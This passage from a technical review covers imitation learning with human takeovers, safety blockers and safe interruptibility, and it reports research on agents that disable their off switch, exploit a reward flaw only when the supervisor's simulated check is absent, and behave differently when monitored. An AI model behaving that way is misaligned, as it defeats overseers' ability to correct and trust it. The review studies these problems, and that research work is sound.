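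In the ring task, the share of actions that people supplied was a poor guide to how well the robots performed alone. That share was 20% for both SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, but the robots succeeded alone in 24% of runs with SafeDAgger and 73% with ThriftyDAgger. When ThriftyDAgger ran without its novelty test, people supplied only 2% of the actions, and the robot still failed alone about half the time. It rarely asked for help, and it failed in 8 of 20 runs even when help was available.

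An alarm can also miss failures. In one of Yu and colleagues' comparisons, ARMADA's alarm went off in 98% of failed runs when the robot poured marbles, but in only 78% when it hung the mug. If nobody is watching the robot, nobody takes over when the alarm misses a failure, which makes the intervention rate look better.

Programs can also provide help in place of people. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a reward for success. Two automatic helpers took over much of the work that people would otherwise have done. One steered the gripper back towards a successful recorded path, and the other carried out a scripted plan. People controlled just 0.77% of the steps during training, compared with 54% for a method that relied on human corrections, but the policy had some form of help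 in 56% of steps. With neither the scripted helper nor human corrections, the final success rate was zero on both tasks tested.

Resets raise a similar problem. Gao and colleagues define a robot's autonomy by how far its work, recovery and continued operation depend on people. By that standard, a robot that needs no takeovers is still not working alone if someone has to pick up its mugs to reset the task.

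Sirius and ARMADA may still have improved their robots. In both cases the success rate rose as the intervention rate fell, which is what real learning would produce. The success rate without help is the stronger evidence, and more recent systems tend to report it. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which describes a successor to Sirius called *Sirius-Fleet*, reports separate scores for the robot alone and for the robot under monitoring.

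Lin and colleagues test the robot alone during training. Their system regularly withholds automatic help for a short stretch, though a person can still step in for safety. Later stretches become longer if the robot makes enough progress along the expected path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or a person has to intervene for safety. The system therefore withdraws help in stages, based on how the robot does without automatic help rather than on how often somebody felt the need to step in. In a task that involved moving a ring, the policy's own success rate rose from zero to 88% during training, and its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

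### Late and early takeovers

Inattention affects the training data as well as the intervention rate. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the overseer takes over just before it would crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at close range. The recording doesn't show how to stay on the path, so the robot will drift again and the overseer will have to take over again.

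Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as the policy improves, because overseers come to trust it and pay less attention. They imitated this in three driving simulations by asking human overseers to tolerate larger errors as training went on. After each takeover, the overseer rated its lateness from 1, for a minor mistake, to 4, for a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. Overseers also delayed without being asked to, either because they failed to react in time or because they noticed a mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover.

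To isolate the effect of late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated humanoid robot that is too hard for people to control, so a trained policy served as the expert and a program set when it took over. They ran HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size. The robot's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, while early terminations roughly tripled. The amount of correction was the same each time, so the difference must come from what the corrections contained.

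Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), uses the ratings to work out which actions caused a takeover. Suppose one overseer, who tolerates a total error of up to 3, takes over after one stretch of driving, while another, with a limit of 2, lets a different stretch pass. The first stretch must contain more error. A network learns from many such comparisons to estimate how much error each action adds. The policy is then trained to copy the expert's actions where those are available, and to avoid high-error actions in every state, including those where nobody took over.

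| Simulation and measure | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|
| Highway: distance covered (simulator units) | 510 | 928 |
| Highway: runs ending in a crash or off the road | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout: task completed | 61% | 72% |
| Roundabout: runs ending in a crash or off the road | 36% | 24% |
| Left turn at an intersection: task completed | 52% | 51% |
| Left turn at an intersection: runs ending in a crash or off the road | 45% | 40% |

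The gain is large on the highway and small at the intersection, where other cars often crashed and blocked the road. Part of the highway gain came from extra runs that nobody supervised. Without them, LfDI crashed or left the road in 50% of runs, still far below 85%. The ratings also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with the tolerance they had asked for, LfDI crashed or left the road in 58% of runs.

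An older method did much worse than HG-DAgger on the highway, and all of its runs ended in a crash or off the road. It treats the states just before a takeover as bad and earlier ones as good, so when a person takes over late, it counts the original mistake as good driving. Sirius has a milder form of this weakness. It discards the two seconds before a takeover, so if the operator takes over five seconds after a mistake begins, the first three seconds stay in the training data as normal behaviour.

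Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that taking over too early is also a problem, because it uses up the expert's time on things the robot can already do. They showed this with a simulated robot that had to open a drawer, pick up an object in an unfamiliar position and put it away. The expert took over at one of six fixed steps, and every policy was trained on the same number of expert actions. The retrained robot succeeded in 42% of runs when the expert took over immediately, which amounts to a full demonstration, and in 78% when the expert took over at step 80.

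TimelyDAgger tries to detect automatically when an expert should take over. It works with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. TimelyDAgger monitors the signals passed from the part of the model that interprets the scene to the part that generates movements. If these signals differ too much from those in successful demonstrations, the expert takes over and finishes the task.

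The expert's first moves then indicate whether the takeover was well timed. If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the takeover came too late, and the system will request help sooner next time. If the robot would have made nearly the same moves as the expert, the takeover came too early, and the system will wait longer. Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues used simulations to compare four ways of collecting data in 15 combinations of task and model. A program played the expert throughout. The "human-gated" method imitated a person who steps in only after a failure, so its takeovers tended to come late. Each method was allowed the same number of expert actions, and the robots worked without help in the final test.

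| How the expert data came about | Average success without help | Best of the four in |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 49% | 0 of 15 |
| Takeover after a failure ("human-gated") | 47% | 1 of 15 |
| Takeover when the policy is uncertain (Diff-DAgger) | 52% | 1 of 15 |
| TimelyDAgger | 70% | 13 of 15 |

Late takeovers did worse than full demonstrations in 12 of the 15 combinations. This is surprising because corrections on the learner's own runs are supposed to fix cloning's weakness. Late takeovers probably did worse because the expert spends much of the budget undoing damage after a failure, so the robot sees too little of the step it got wrong. Human overseers may do better than this stand-in because they can often anticipate a failure.

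TimelyDAgger's timing could still improve. In the drawer task with the unfamiliar object position, it reached 66%, while the best reported result with a fixed takeover step was 78%. But a fixed step only works if somebody knows in advance where the robot will have trouble.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a real task in which a robot picked up a cable, passed it between its grippers and plugged it into a board. They moved the board from its training position, so most of the difficulty was in plugging in the cable. TimelyDAgger again had the highest success rate, but here the human-gated method beat full demonstrations. Full demonstrations used much of the budget on picking up and passing the cable, which the robot could already do.

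### Learning from corrections and from the robot's own attempts

If an overseer prevents every failure, the data contains no failures. Liu and colleagues tried offline reinforcement learning on Sirius's recordings. The method has to learn which states tend to end well, but every recorded run had ended in success, and the policies did poorly.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, keep the failures. Their model comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and its training method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, human takeovers and the robot's own attempts. After general training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, RECAP goes through the following steps one or more times for each task:

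1. The robot attempts the task. People record whether each attempt succeeded and may take over to correct mistakes.
2. A separate network learns from all the data so far to predict how long the robot still needs to finish the task. The prediction worsens when something goes wrong.
3. Each action receives a mark for whether it improved the robot's prospects by more than expected.
4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the mark as an additional input. At work, the robot receives the "good" mark and produces the kind of action that went with it.

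So the robot can learn from a bad attempt even if nobody corrected it. It can also become faster than the people who trained it, whereas a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These runs last far longer than the laboratory trials of Sirius or ARMADA, giving errors more time to accumulate. The gains in speed and reliability are for the whole method and don't show how much of the improvement came from the takeovers. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots in shops, again with an operator who steps in only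 when the robot behaves erratically or is failing.

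## Reinforcement learners whose actions a person can block

Unlike an imitation learner, which can copy how an expert got it out of trouble, a reinforcement learner has no example to copy. It tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward, so if a person saves it from the result of a bad action, that action can look harmless. The person becomes part of the learner's environment, like a guard rail on a road. A policy that relies on the person may show no compounding error, because each mistake is caught before it leads to others, and then fail as soon as the person stops intervening.

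Interventions can also teach an agent to avoid the places where people intervene. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns the robot nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth at most 0.5 on average, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors. If the owner later waterproofs the robot and the interventions stop, a robot that has learnt to stay indoors will keep doing so until further learning changes its policy.

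### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. Their scheme had three stages:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours (the paper's summary gives four). If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe one to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty.
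2. A network called the Blocker trains on the person's decisions until it can imitate them. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The person leaves. The Blocker takes over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed, and stays on for good.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so overseeing took no skill at the games.

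| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Without oversight | With the person, then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | shooting one's own defensive barriers | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | losing a life on Level 1 | over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of Level 1, where it scored more points than on the unfamiliar Level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent found another way, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker had probably seen nothing like this in training, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers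 then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is still one death every 10,000 frames.

The agents also kept attempting blocked actions. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in a hundred games. Saunders and colleagues looked for the cause by switching off learning, randomness or both:

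| Agent in Pong | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some randomness in its choices | 0.012 |
| Still learning, always picks its likeliest action | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, some randomness | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, always picks its likeliest action | 0 |

The attempts fell only when learning stopped, which suggests *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent that avoids the zone no longer receives the penalty, so it gradually forgets to stay away and tries again.

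In one comparison that came close to a real withdrawal, a person blocked another group of agents at first and then stopped, while the penalties continued. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than anything an agent could gain by causing a catastrophe. Catastrophes became rare but never stopped. Removing the Blocker from an agent that is still learning would therefore be unwise. A Pong agent that has stopped learning might not need it, although the zero in the table comes from games in which the Blocker was on.

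The scheme also takes far more human time if the overseer waits until the agent behaves well before training the Blocker to take over, and they may never finish. The overseer's total time is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the Blocker and by the average number of frames it takes to see one. In Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 120 examples × 166 frames, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learnt to avoid the zone, only about one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt to enter it, so collecting the same 120 examples would take around 110 days.

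Some roboticists accept that a policy will depend on an automatic corrector, and they leave the corrector in place. The corrector is a *safety filter*, a program that replaces unsafe actions before they reach the machine. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) recommends training with the filter on so that the policy can learn to account for it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a policy eventually performs as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind, provided that the filter stops every violation and otherwise interferes as little as possible. This guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) learn to choose actions that the filter doesn't need to override, and the paper calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. A policy trained in this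 way may never have experienced the result of an unsafe action, so these arguments don't predict how it would behave without the filter.

### Which learning algorithms adapt to the overseer

Two agents can learn opposite behaviours from the same interventions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) traces the difference to the learning algorithm. The paper distinguishes the action a policy selects from the action that takes effect, which an overseer may have changed.

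Three of the algorithms they analysed keep a table of *Q-values*. A Q-value estimates the total reward that follows if a certain action takes effect in a certain state. After every step, the algorithm moves the Q-value of the action that took effect towards the reward just received plus the discounted Q-value of one action in the next state. The algorithms differ in their choice of that next action:

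- *Q-learning* uses the action with the highest Q-value, even if the overseer would never allow it.
- *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the policy, before the overseer changes anything.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that takes effect. Its Q-values therefore reflect later interventions, but it still selects its present action as if nobody would change it.

*Evolution strategies* try out many slightly different policies and move towards those with the highest total reward, rather than keeping a table. Anything the overseer does that changes this total therefore affects which policies they move towards.

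Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, whereas evolution strategies search for the policy that is best with the interventions in place. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same policy as Q-learning even though it learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*) and Q-learning learns about another one (*off-policy*). This contradicts earlier researchers' view that the on-policy/off-policy distinction explains such differences.

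### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot can take the street, for a reward of 6, or go through a shopping arcade. In the arcade it earns 7 if it walks and 10 if it runs. The designers forgot to penalise running among shoppers, so an overseer halts the robot whenever it tries, and a halted delivery earns 0. The overseer misses one attempt in a hundred. Ignoring discounting and exploration, the four algorithms arrive at these policies:

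| Algorithm | Learnt policy | Average reward with the overseer | Reward after the overseer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | arcade, run | 0.1 | 10 |
| Empirical Sarsa | street | 6 | 6 |
| Evolution strategies | arcade, walk | 7 | 7 |

The Q-learning robot gives running a value of 10, because it received a reward of 10 on the rare occasions when running took effect. It attributes the zeros from blocked attempts to halting. It therefore tries to run on every delivery, and when the overseer leaves, it runs through the shoppers without any change in its policy. The Empirical Sarsa robot also prefers running once it is in the arcade, but it has learnt that trips there nearly always end in a halt, so it takes the street. Its intervention rate is zero, although it would run through the arcade if somebody closed the street. The robot trained by evolution strategies walks,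 and continues to walk after the overseer has left. If learning continues, the Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies robots can both discover that running now gives a reward of 10.

Now suppose the reward is correct. Running ends in a fall down some steps, which scores −50, and the overseer blocks running by making the robot walk instead of halting it. If the overseer misses one attempt in a hundred, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa can learn from those misses that running is bad. Under evolution strategies, a policy that always tries to run averages 0.99 × 7 − 0.01 × 50 = 6.43, while one that walks scores 7. The overseer has reduced the disadvantage of running from 57 points to 0.57, which evolution strategies could easily miss because the scores are noisy. If the overseer never misses, both policies score exactly 7. The search may then settle on running, and the robot will fall the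 first time it makes a delivery without the overseer.

A perfect overseer also causes a problem for the other three algorithms. The convergence proofs assume that every action takes effect in every state again and again. If the overseer blocks every attempt to run, that assumption fails, and the Q-value of running stays at its initial value.

The result also depends on which action the algorithm records. If Q-learning records the action the robot *proposed*, then a proposal to run followed by a rescue looks as good as walking, and the overseer becomes part of the environment after all. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by penalising the proposal, which let the agent learn from a block without experiencing the catastrophe.

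### Ignoring the overseer has advantages and costs

Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms on small grids. On one grid, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled it. On another grid, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made most later moves random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the bottle, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. An algorithm that doesn't account for interventions has no incentive to resist them, but it also doesn't account for damage that changes its own actions.

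In a third test, a supervisor simulated the policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor kept stopping them. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that completed the simulated task properly and exploited the flaw only in the real one. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earned less reward, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor.

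Orseau and Armstrong had earlier made this kind of blindness a design goal. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its own policy still tends towards the one that would be best without further interruptions, however people interrupt it during learning. Q-learning meets this definition under suitable conditions on exploration. Ordinary Sarsa, which corresponds to Empirical Sarsa, does not, but a version whose updates use actions drawn from its own policy does. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn at once.

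The definition has two conditions that matter for withdrawal. One is that the button must sometimes fail, because otherwise the agent may never explore enough to learn the task. The failures become rarer over time. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the button might still fail once in a hundred presses at the 10,000th visit. That rate is tolerable if the button keeps a robot from getting wet, but not if it keeps a car from hitting a pedestrian.

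The other condition is that the reward is correct. In the arcade example, a safely interruptible robot learns to run because running is the best policy for the reward it was given. Someone who wants to withdraw the overseer therefore needs a learner that ignores interventions if the reward is correct. If the reward is wrong, they need one that learns from interventions.

Neither theory shows how *policy-gradient* methods behave. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly according to the rewards that follow. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether they can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one, which behaved unlike any of the four algorithms above, but they did not work out what it converges to. The Pong agent in *Trial without Error* used a policy-gradient method.

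### Learning when to ask

An agent could also learn when it needs an overseer. Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (October 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a person. At every step, an existing policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to *play*, which carries out the proposal, or to *ask*, and at the same time the person chooses whether to *trust* or to *oversee*. The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

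The main guarantee is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some state, the person does not lose by it. It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function Φ captures what either player gains by changing their own policy. Each player's expected total reward then has two parts:

agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the person's policy

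person's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's policy

If only the agent changes its policy, the second part of its value stays the same, so any gain for the agent must come from a rise in Φ. The person's value rises by the same amount, plus any change in its own second part. The other assumption, the *ask-burden* condition, is that the second part of the person's value does not fall when the agent asks less. This rules out cases in which the person benefits from the questions themselves.

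The main experiments satisfy both assumptions in the simplest way, by giving the two players the same reward. The guarantee then holds almost by definition, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other, but it does not cover harms that the shared reward leaves out. Overman and Bayati treat the assumptions as specifications for the designer to meet, not as facts about people.

They also prove a weaker version for players whose rewards differ by small private amounts. If each private amount is at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This bound can be loose. In one of their experiments, a simulated agent crossed a grid containing lava, and each check reduced only the overseer's reward by 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 points, four times the penalty for entering lava. Training still ended with no violations, although the bound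 did not guarantee this.

### The language-model experiment

For a more realistic test, Overman and Bayati used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or a payment service. In one, a user hosting a party asks the assistant to unlock the door from 8 PM for everyone invited by email. The assistant has to work out who was invited and when their access should end. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, turned each scenario into a small map of safe steps, risky steps and outcomes.

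Both players, including the "human" overseer, were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with separately trained add-on weights. Completing a task earned 30 points. Asking carried a penalty of 3 points, overseeing another 3, and a violation between 18 and 50. In the party scenario, the expected score is −32 points for an assistant that never asks, and about −18 for one that asks at every step and has an overseer that always checks. The models were trained on 114 scenarios with a policy-gradient method and tested on the other 30.

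| Average of ten training runs | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps: agent asks | about 85% | over 99% |
| Risky steps: overseer checks | about 85% | nearly 100% |
| Safe steps: agent asks | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Safe steps: overseer checks | 40–50% | 2.7% |

On average, the two models cut oversight from about 40–50% of safe steps to below 10%, while increasing it at risky ones. In one run, however, the agent still asked at 19% of safe steps. The task also gave the models considerable help, since their instructions told them to ask or check when a request was ambiguous. The description of a risky step often mentioned what was missing, such as an end time for the guests' access, and if the agent asked and the overseer checked, the scenario always continued safely. The experiment therefore tests whether two models can learn when a check is worthwhile, but not whether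 a busy person would spot the mistake.

The agent also does not become any safer on its own, because Overman and Bayati deliberately leave the underlying policy unchanged and train only the decision to ask. In the lava task, that policy's usual route leads through all three patches of lava. If the overseer left, the agent could ask at every dangerous step and the proposed action would still go ahead. A low rate of checks is evidence that the players have learnt where help matters, and the remaining checks may be the ones the agent needs.

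Whether an agent cooperates with oversight also depends on what it has learnt to do without oversight. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can widen the difference between a model's monitored and unmonitored behaviour.

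## Control tasks where imitation without corrections succeeds or fails

Behavioural cloning trains an agent on recordings, without corrections, so the agent loses no corrections when its overseer leaves. The usual argument against cloning is that errors compound, with a bound of εT² for error rate ε and run length T. This bound takes ε as given. Foster and colleagues instead asked how low cloning can push ε with a given number of recordings, and found that under certain conditions longer runs need not make the result any worse.

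### Cloning that does not get worse with longer runs

The result applies to policies trained with *logarithmic loss*, which language models also use when learning to predict text. At each recorded step, the learner assigns a probability to every possible action, and its loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the expert's action. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total loss for a run depends on the probability that the learner would have copied the whole run.

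Suppose the first step of a task leads either to a safe route or into a trap, and the expert always takes the safe route. A learner picks the safe route 90% of the time and makes no mistakes after that.

| Steps in the run | Average mistakes per step | Logarithmic loss per run | Chance of copying the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.105 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.105 | 90% |

The learner makes a tenth as many mistakes per step on the longer task, but it falls into the trap just as often. At 1,000 steps, a policy with a mistake rate of 0.1% per step could fall into the trap on every run. Limiting the logarithmic loss to 0.105 per run instead ensures that the policy copies at least nine runs in ten, whatever their length.

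The proof also works with whole runs. Until the learner and the expert first choose differently, they are in the same states. The chance that they differ somewhere in a run is therefore the same on the learner's runs as on the expert's, and recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, each run in which they differ costs at most R. For n recordings and a choice among |Π| policies, Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

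reward lost compared with the expert ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The limit on the learner's loss does not depend on the horizon. With 1,000 recordings and a million candidate policies, the learner loses at most 14% of R with 95% confidence, whether a run takes ten steps or ten thousand. The εT² bound still holds, but the guaranteed upper limit on ε now shrinks as runs get longer.

This result depends on several conditions:

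- The total reward has to stay within a fixed range, as when a run simply passes or fails. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss can grow linearly.
- The learner has to be able to represent the expert's policy.
- The learner has to share its weights across steps. With a separate policy for each step, ln|Π| itself grows with T, and quadratic growth can return.
- The expert has to take the same action whenever it is in the same state. Two perfect copies of an expert that chooses at random would often differ, so the proof above fails. The guarantee then improves only with the square root of n, and if every step earns reward, the number of recordings required can grow with T².

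Corrections cannot improve on this guarantee in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which every method, including DAgger, loses at least an amount proportional to T/n, even though the expert can recover from any mistake with a loss of 1.

The choice of loss matters only if training leaves some error. A deterministic learner that reproduces every recorded action exactly gets the same guarantee from counting mistakes as from logarithmic loss. If some error remains, the guarantee for logarithmic loss still does not depend explicitly on T, but it uses the error over a whole run, so a fixed error at every step adds up to more over a longer run.

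Corrections can also help for reasons unrelated to task length. In one two-step example, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, while a simple rule for the second action repairs any mistake in the first. Cloning needs many recordings to learn the complicated rule, but DAgger needs only a few runs because its learner can get the first action wrong and learn the repair.

### Tests on runs of different lengths

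Foster and colleagues tested the theory with trained networks as experts. Each learner had the same network design as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's policy. On two tasks they varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The gap between learner and expert hardly changed with length in Walker2d, where a simulated pair of legs has to walk. The gap shrank in the Atari game Beamrider, perhaps because longer recordings contain more data.

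Two other tasks went less well. A simulated car that had to dodge obstacles on a grid did slightly worse on longer routes. A small GPT-2 language model, trained from scratch to close every open bracket in the right order, did clearly worse when it had more brackets to write.

Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, since longer bracket sequences require a more complex policy. Their evidence is that a measure of the size of the expert's weights grew with length, much more for the brackets than for the car. That measure is only a rough proxy for complexity, so compounding errors may still have contributed.

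The tests also don't show that logarithmic loss caused the good results. Squared error, which penalises the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, did about as well in Walker2d and the car task. The two losses are nearly equivalent in Walker2d for the type of policy used.

### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

A learner can press the same button as the expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. When steering, its chance of copying a whole run is therefore zero, so the argument based on copying whole runs guarantees nothing. The learner's performance depends on whether its small errors fade or grow.

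Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where every disturbance fades quickly, both when nobody acts and when the expert acts. The expert is deterministic and responds smoothly (small changes in the state lead to small changes in its action). Suppose the learner also responds smoothly, using only the current state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state. Then, on the worst of these systems, its error when it acts on its own for T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the lowest error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. 1.05ᵀ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

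No training method that uses only the recordings can avoid this if it produces a policy of this simple kind. If disturbances can grow when nobody acts, the factor becomes 2ᵀ, and more complicated policies don't help.

The growth comes from feedback between the learner's actions and the states that follow. The proof uses two systems, called A and B here, each with two changing quantities, "drift" and "tilt". In system A, drift causes tilt, and tilt pushes drift back towards zero, so the system settles. The expert cancels this effect of tilt and counters drift directly. But the recordings contain no drift, so they show only how the expert cancels the effect of tilt. A learner that copies this removes the system's own protection against drift and has to guess how to counter drift directly.

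In system B, the expert responds to drift in the opposite direction, but its recordings look exactly the same. For one version of the two systems, their equations give the following factors by which drift grows or shrinks at every step, once the learner has copied the response to tilt:

| Learner's response to drift | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's response in A | 0 | 2.09 |
| None | 1.13 | 0.97 |
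| Best compromise | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| The expert's response in B | 2.09 | 0 |

Every choice leads to a factor above 1 in at least one system. With the best compromise, a one-millimetre error grows to about ten centimetres in 100 steps. A learner that took no action would be safe in both systems, because it would leave the effect of tilt in place, but it would not be imitating the expert.

In simulations of such a system, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell during training, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy because they let the system settle.

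A learner could identify which system it is in from a single correction in a state with some drift. A learner with a memory could also identify the system by observing the effect of its first action. If the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around its usual path, ordinary cloning avoids the exponential growth.

The exponential result, like εT², is a worst case. Foster and colleagues found no such growth over 500 steps in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions.

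### Committing to several actions at once

A learner that reacts badly to its own errors may do better if it reacts less often. In *action chunking*, the policy observes the state once, chooses several actions and carries them all out before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that settle by themselves. Earlier errors fade during a chunk because the learner isn't reacting to them.

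With long enough chunks, the error over a full run is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the run is. The chunks can be fairly short, since the length required grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. But the proof assumes that the planned actions would keep some simulated version of the system stable, which ordinary training does not enforce.

Chunking still worked in tests without that safeguard. Zhang and colleagues trained learners on 100 recordings, each 64 steps long, of a system built like system A. All the learners matched the recordings almost perfectly, with a training error of at most one in a million. When the learner that chose one action at a time was put to use, its error still grew exponentially. Longer chunks reduced this growth.

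In a harder task, a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool. Carrying out longer chunks of actions raised its success rate sharply, while predicting many actions and carrying out only the first helped little. The success rate fell again when the chunks were very long. With chunks of 32 actions, the arm moved for about a second and a half without taking in a new observation.

The arm has a fast low-level controller that keeps it close to its target position, so small errors fade. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has no such controller, and chunking made its performance much worse.

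### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

If disturbances don't fade by themselves, no method that learns only from ordinary recordings can prevent errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. The recordings must also show the expert recovering from errors. *Noise injection* achieves this by adding random disturbances to the expert's actions during the demonstration. Pomerleau had considered having the driver of his van swerve deliberately but worried that the network would learn to swerve. Noise injection avoids that problem by recording the expert's intended action instead of the disturbed one.

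This approach to imitation learning goes back to *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017). DART first trains a learner on some demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the expert's. It then collects more demonstrations while adding noise to the expert's actions. The noise has the same pattern as the measured differences and is scaled to the error expected of the final learner. DART then retrains the learner on all the data. The learner never has to act during training, so nobody has to correct its runs.

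Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated walking and running tasks, with a trained network as the expert. The finished policies did equally well. On the hardest task, a humanoid with 17 controls, DART needed about a third of DAgger's computing time. During data collection, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. A real robot would probably have fallen many times under DAgger.

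Four people taught a Toyota robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle hidden behind other groceries. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations, followed by 30 more for each method. The robot succeeded in 49% of attempts after ordinary demonstrations and in 79% after demonstrations with noise. With stronger noise, the success rate fell to 72%, possibly because the people found the robot hard to control.

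Zhang and colleagues use a simpler scheme. They fix the strength of the noise in advance, make it equal in all directions and collect all the data at once. They prove that the learner's error in use is then at most proportional to T times its error on the recordings, if the system and the policies are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. The system amplifies noise most in the directions where the learner's errors would grow fastest, so the expert demonstrates recovery where the learner most needs it.

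About half the recordings should be free of noise. With constant noise, an expert that always returns to the exact centre of a path will nearly always be slightly off-centre, so the learner almost never sees what to do at the centre.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, again with trained networks as experts. Each run had up to 300 steps. They trained five learners per setting and tested each on 100 runs. DAgger and DART had the same number of training runs, divided into five rounds. In DAgger, the expert acted on half the steps.

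| | HalfCheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Noise strengths tested | 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 |
| Result of noise injection | with enough noise, much better than plain cloning and on a par with DAgger and DART | reliable improvement |
| Result of DAgger and DART | on a par with noise injection | could be worse than noise injection |

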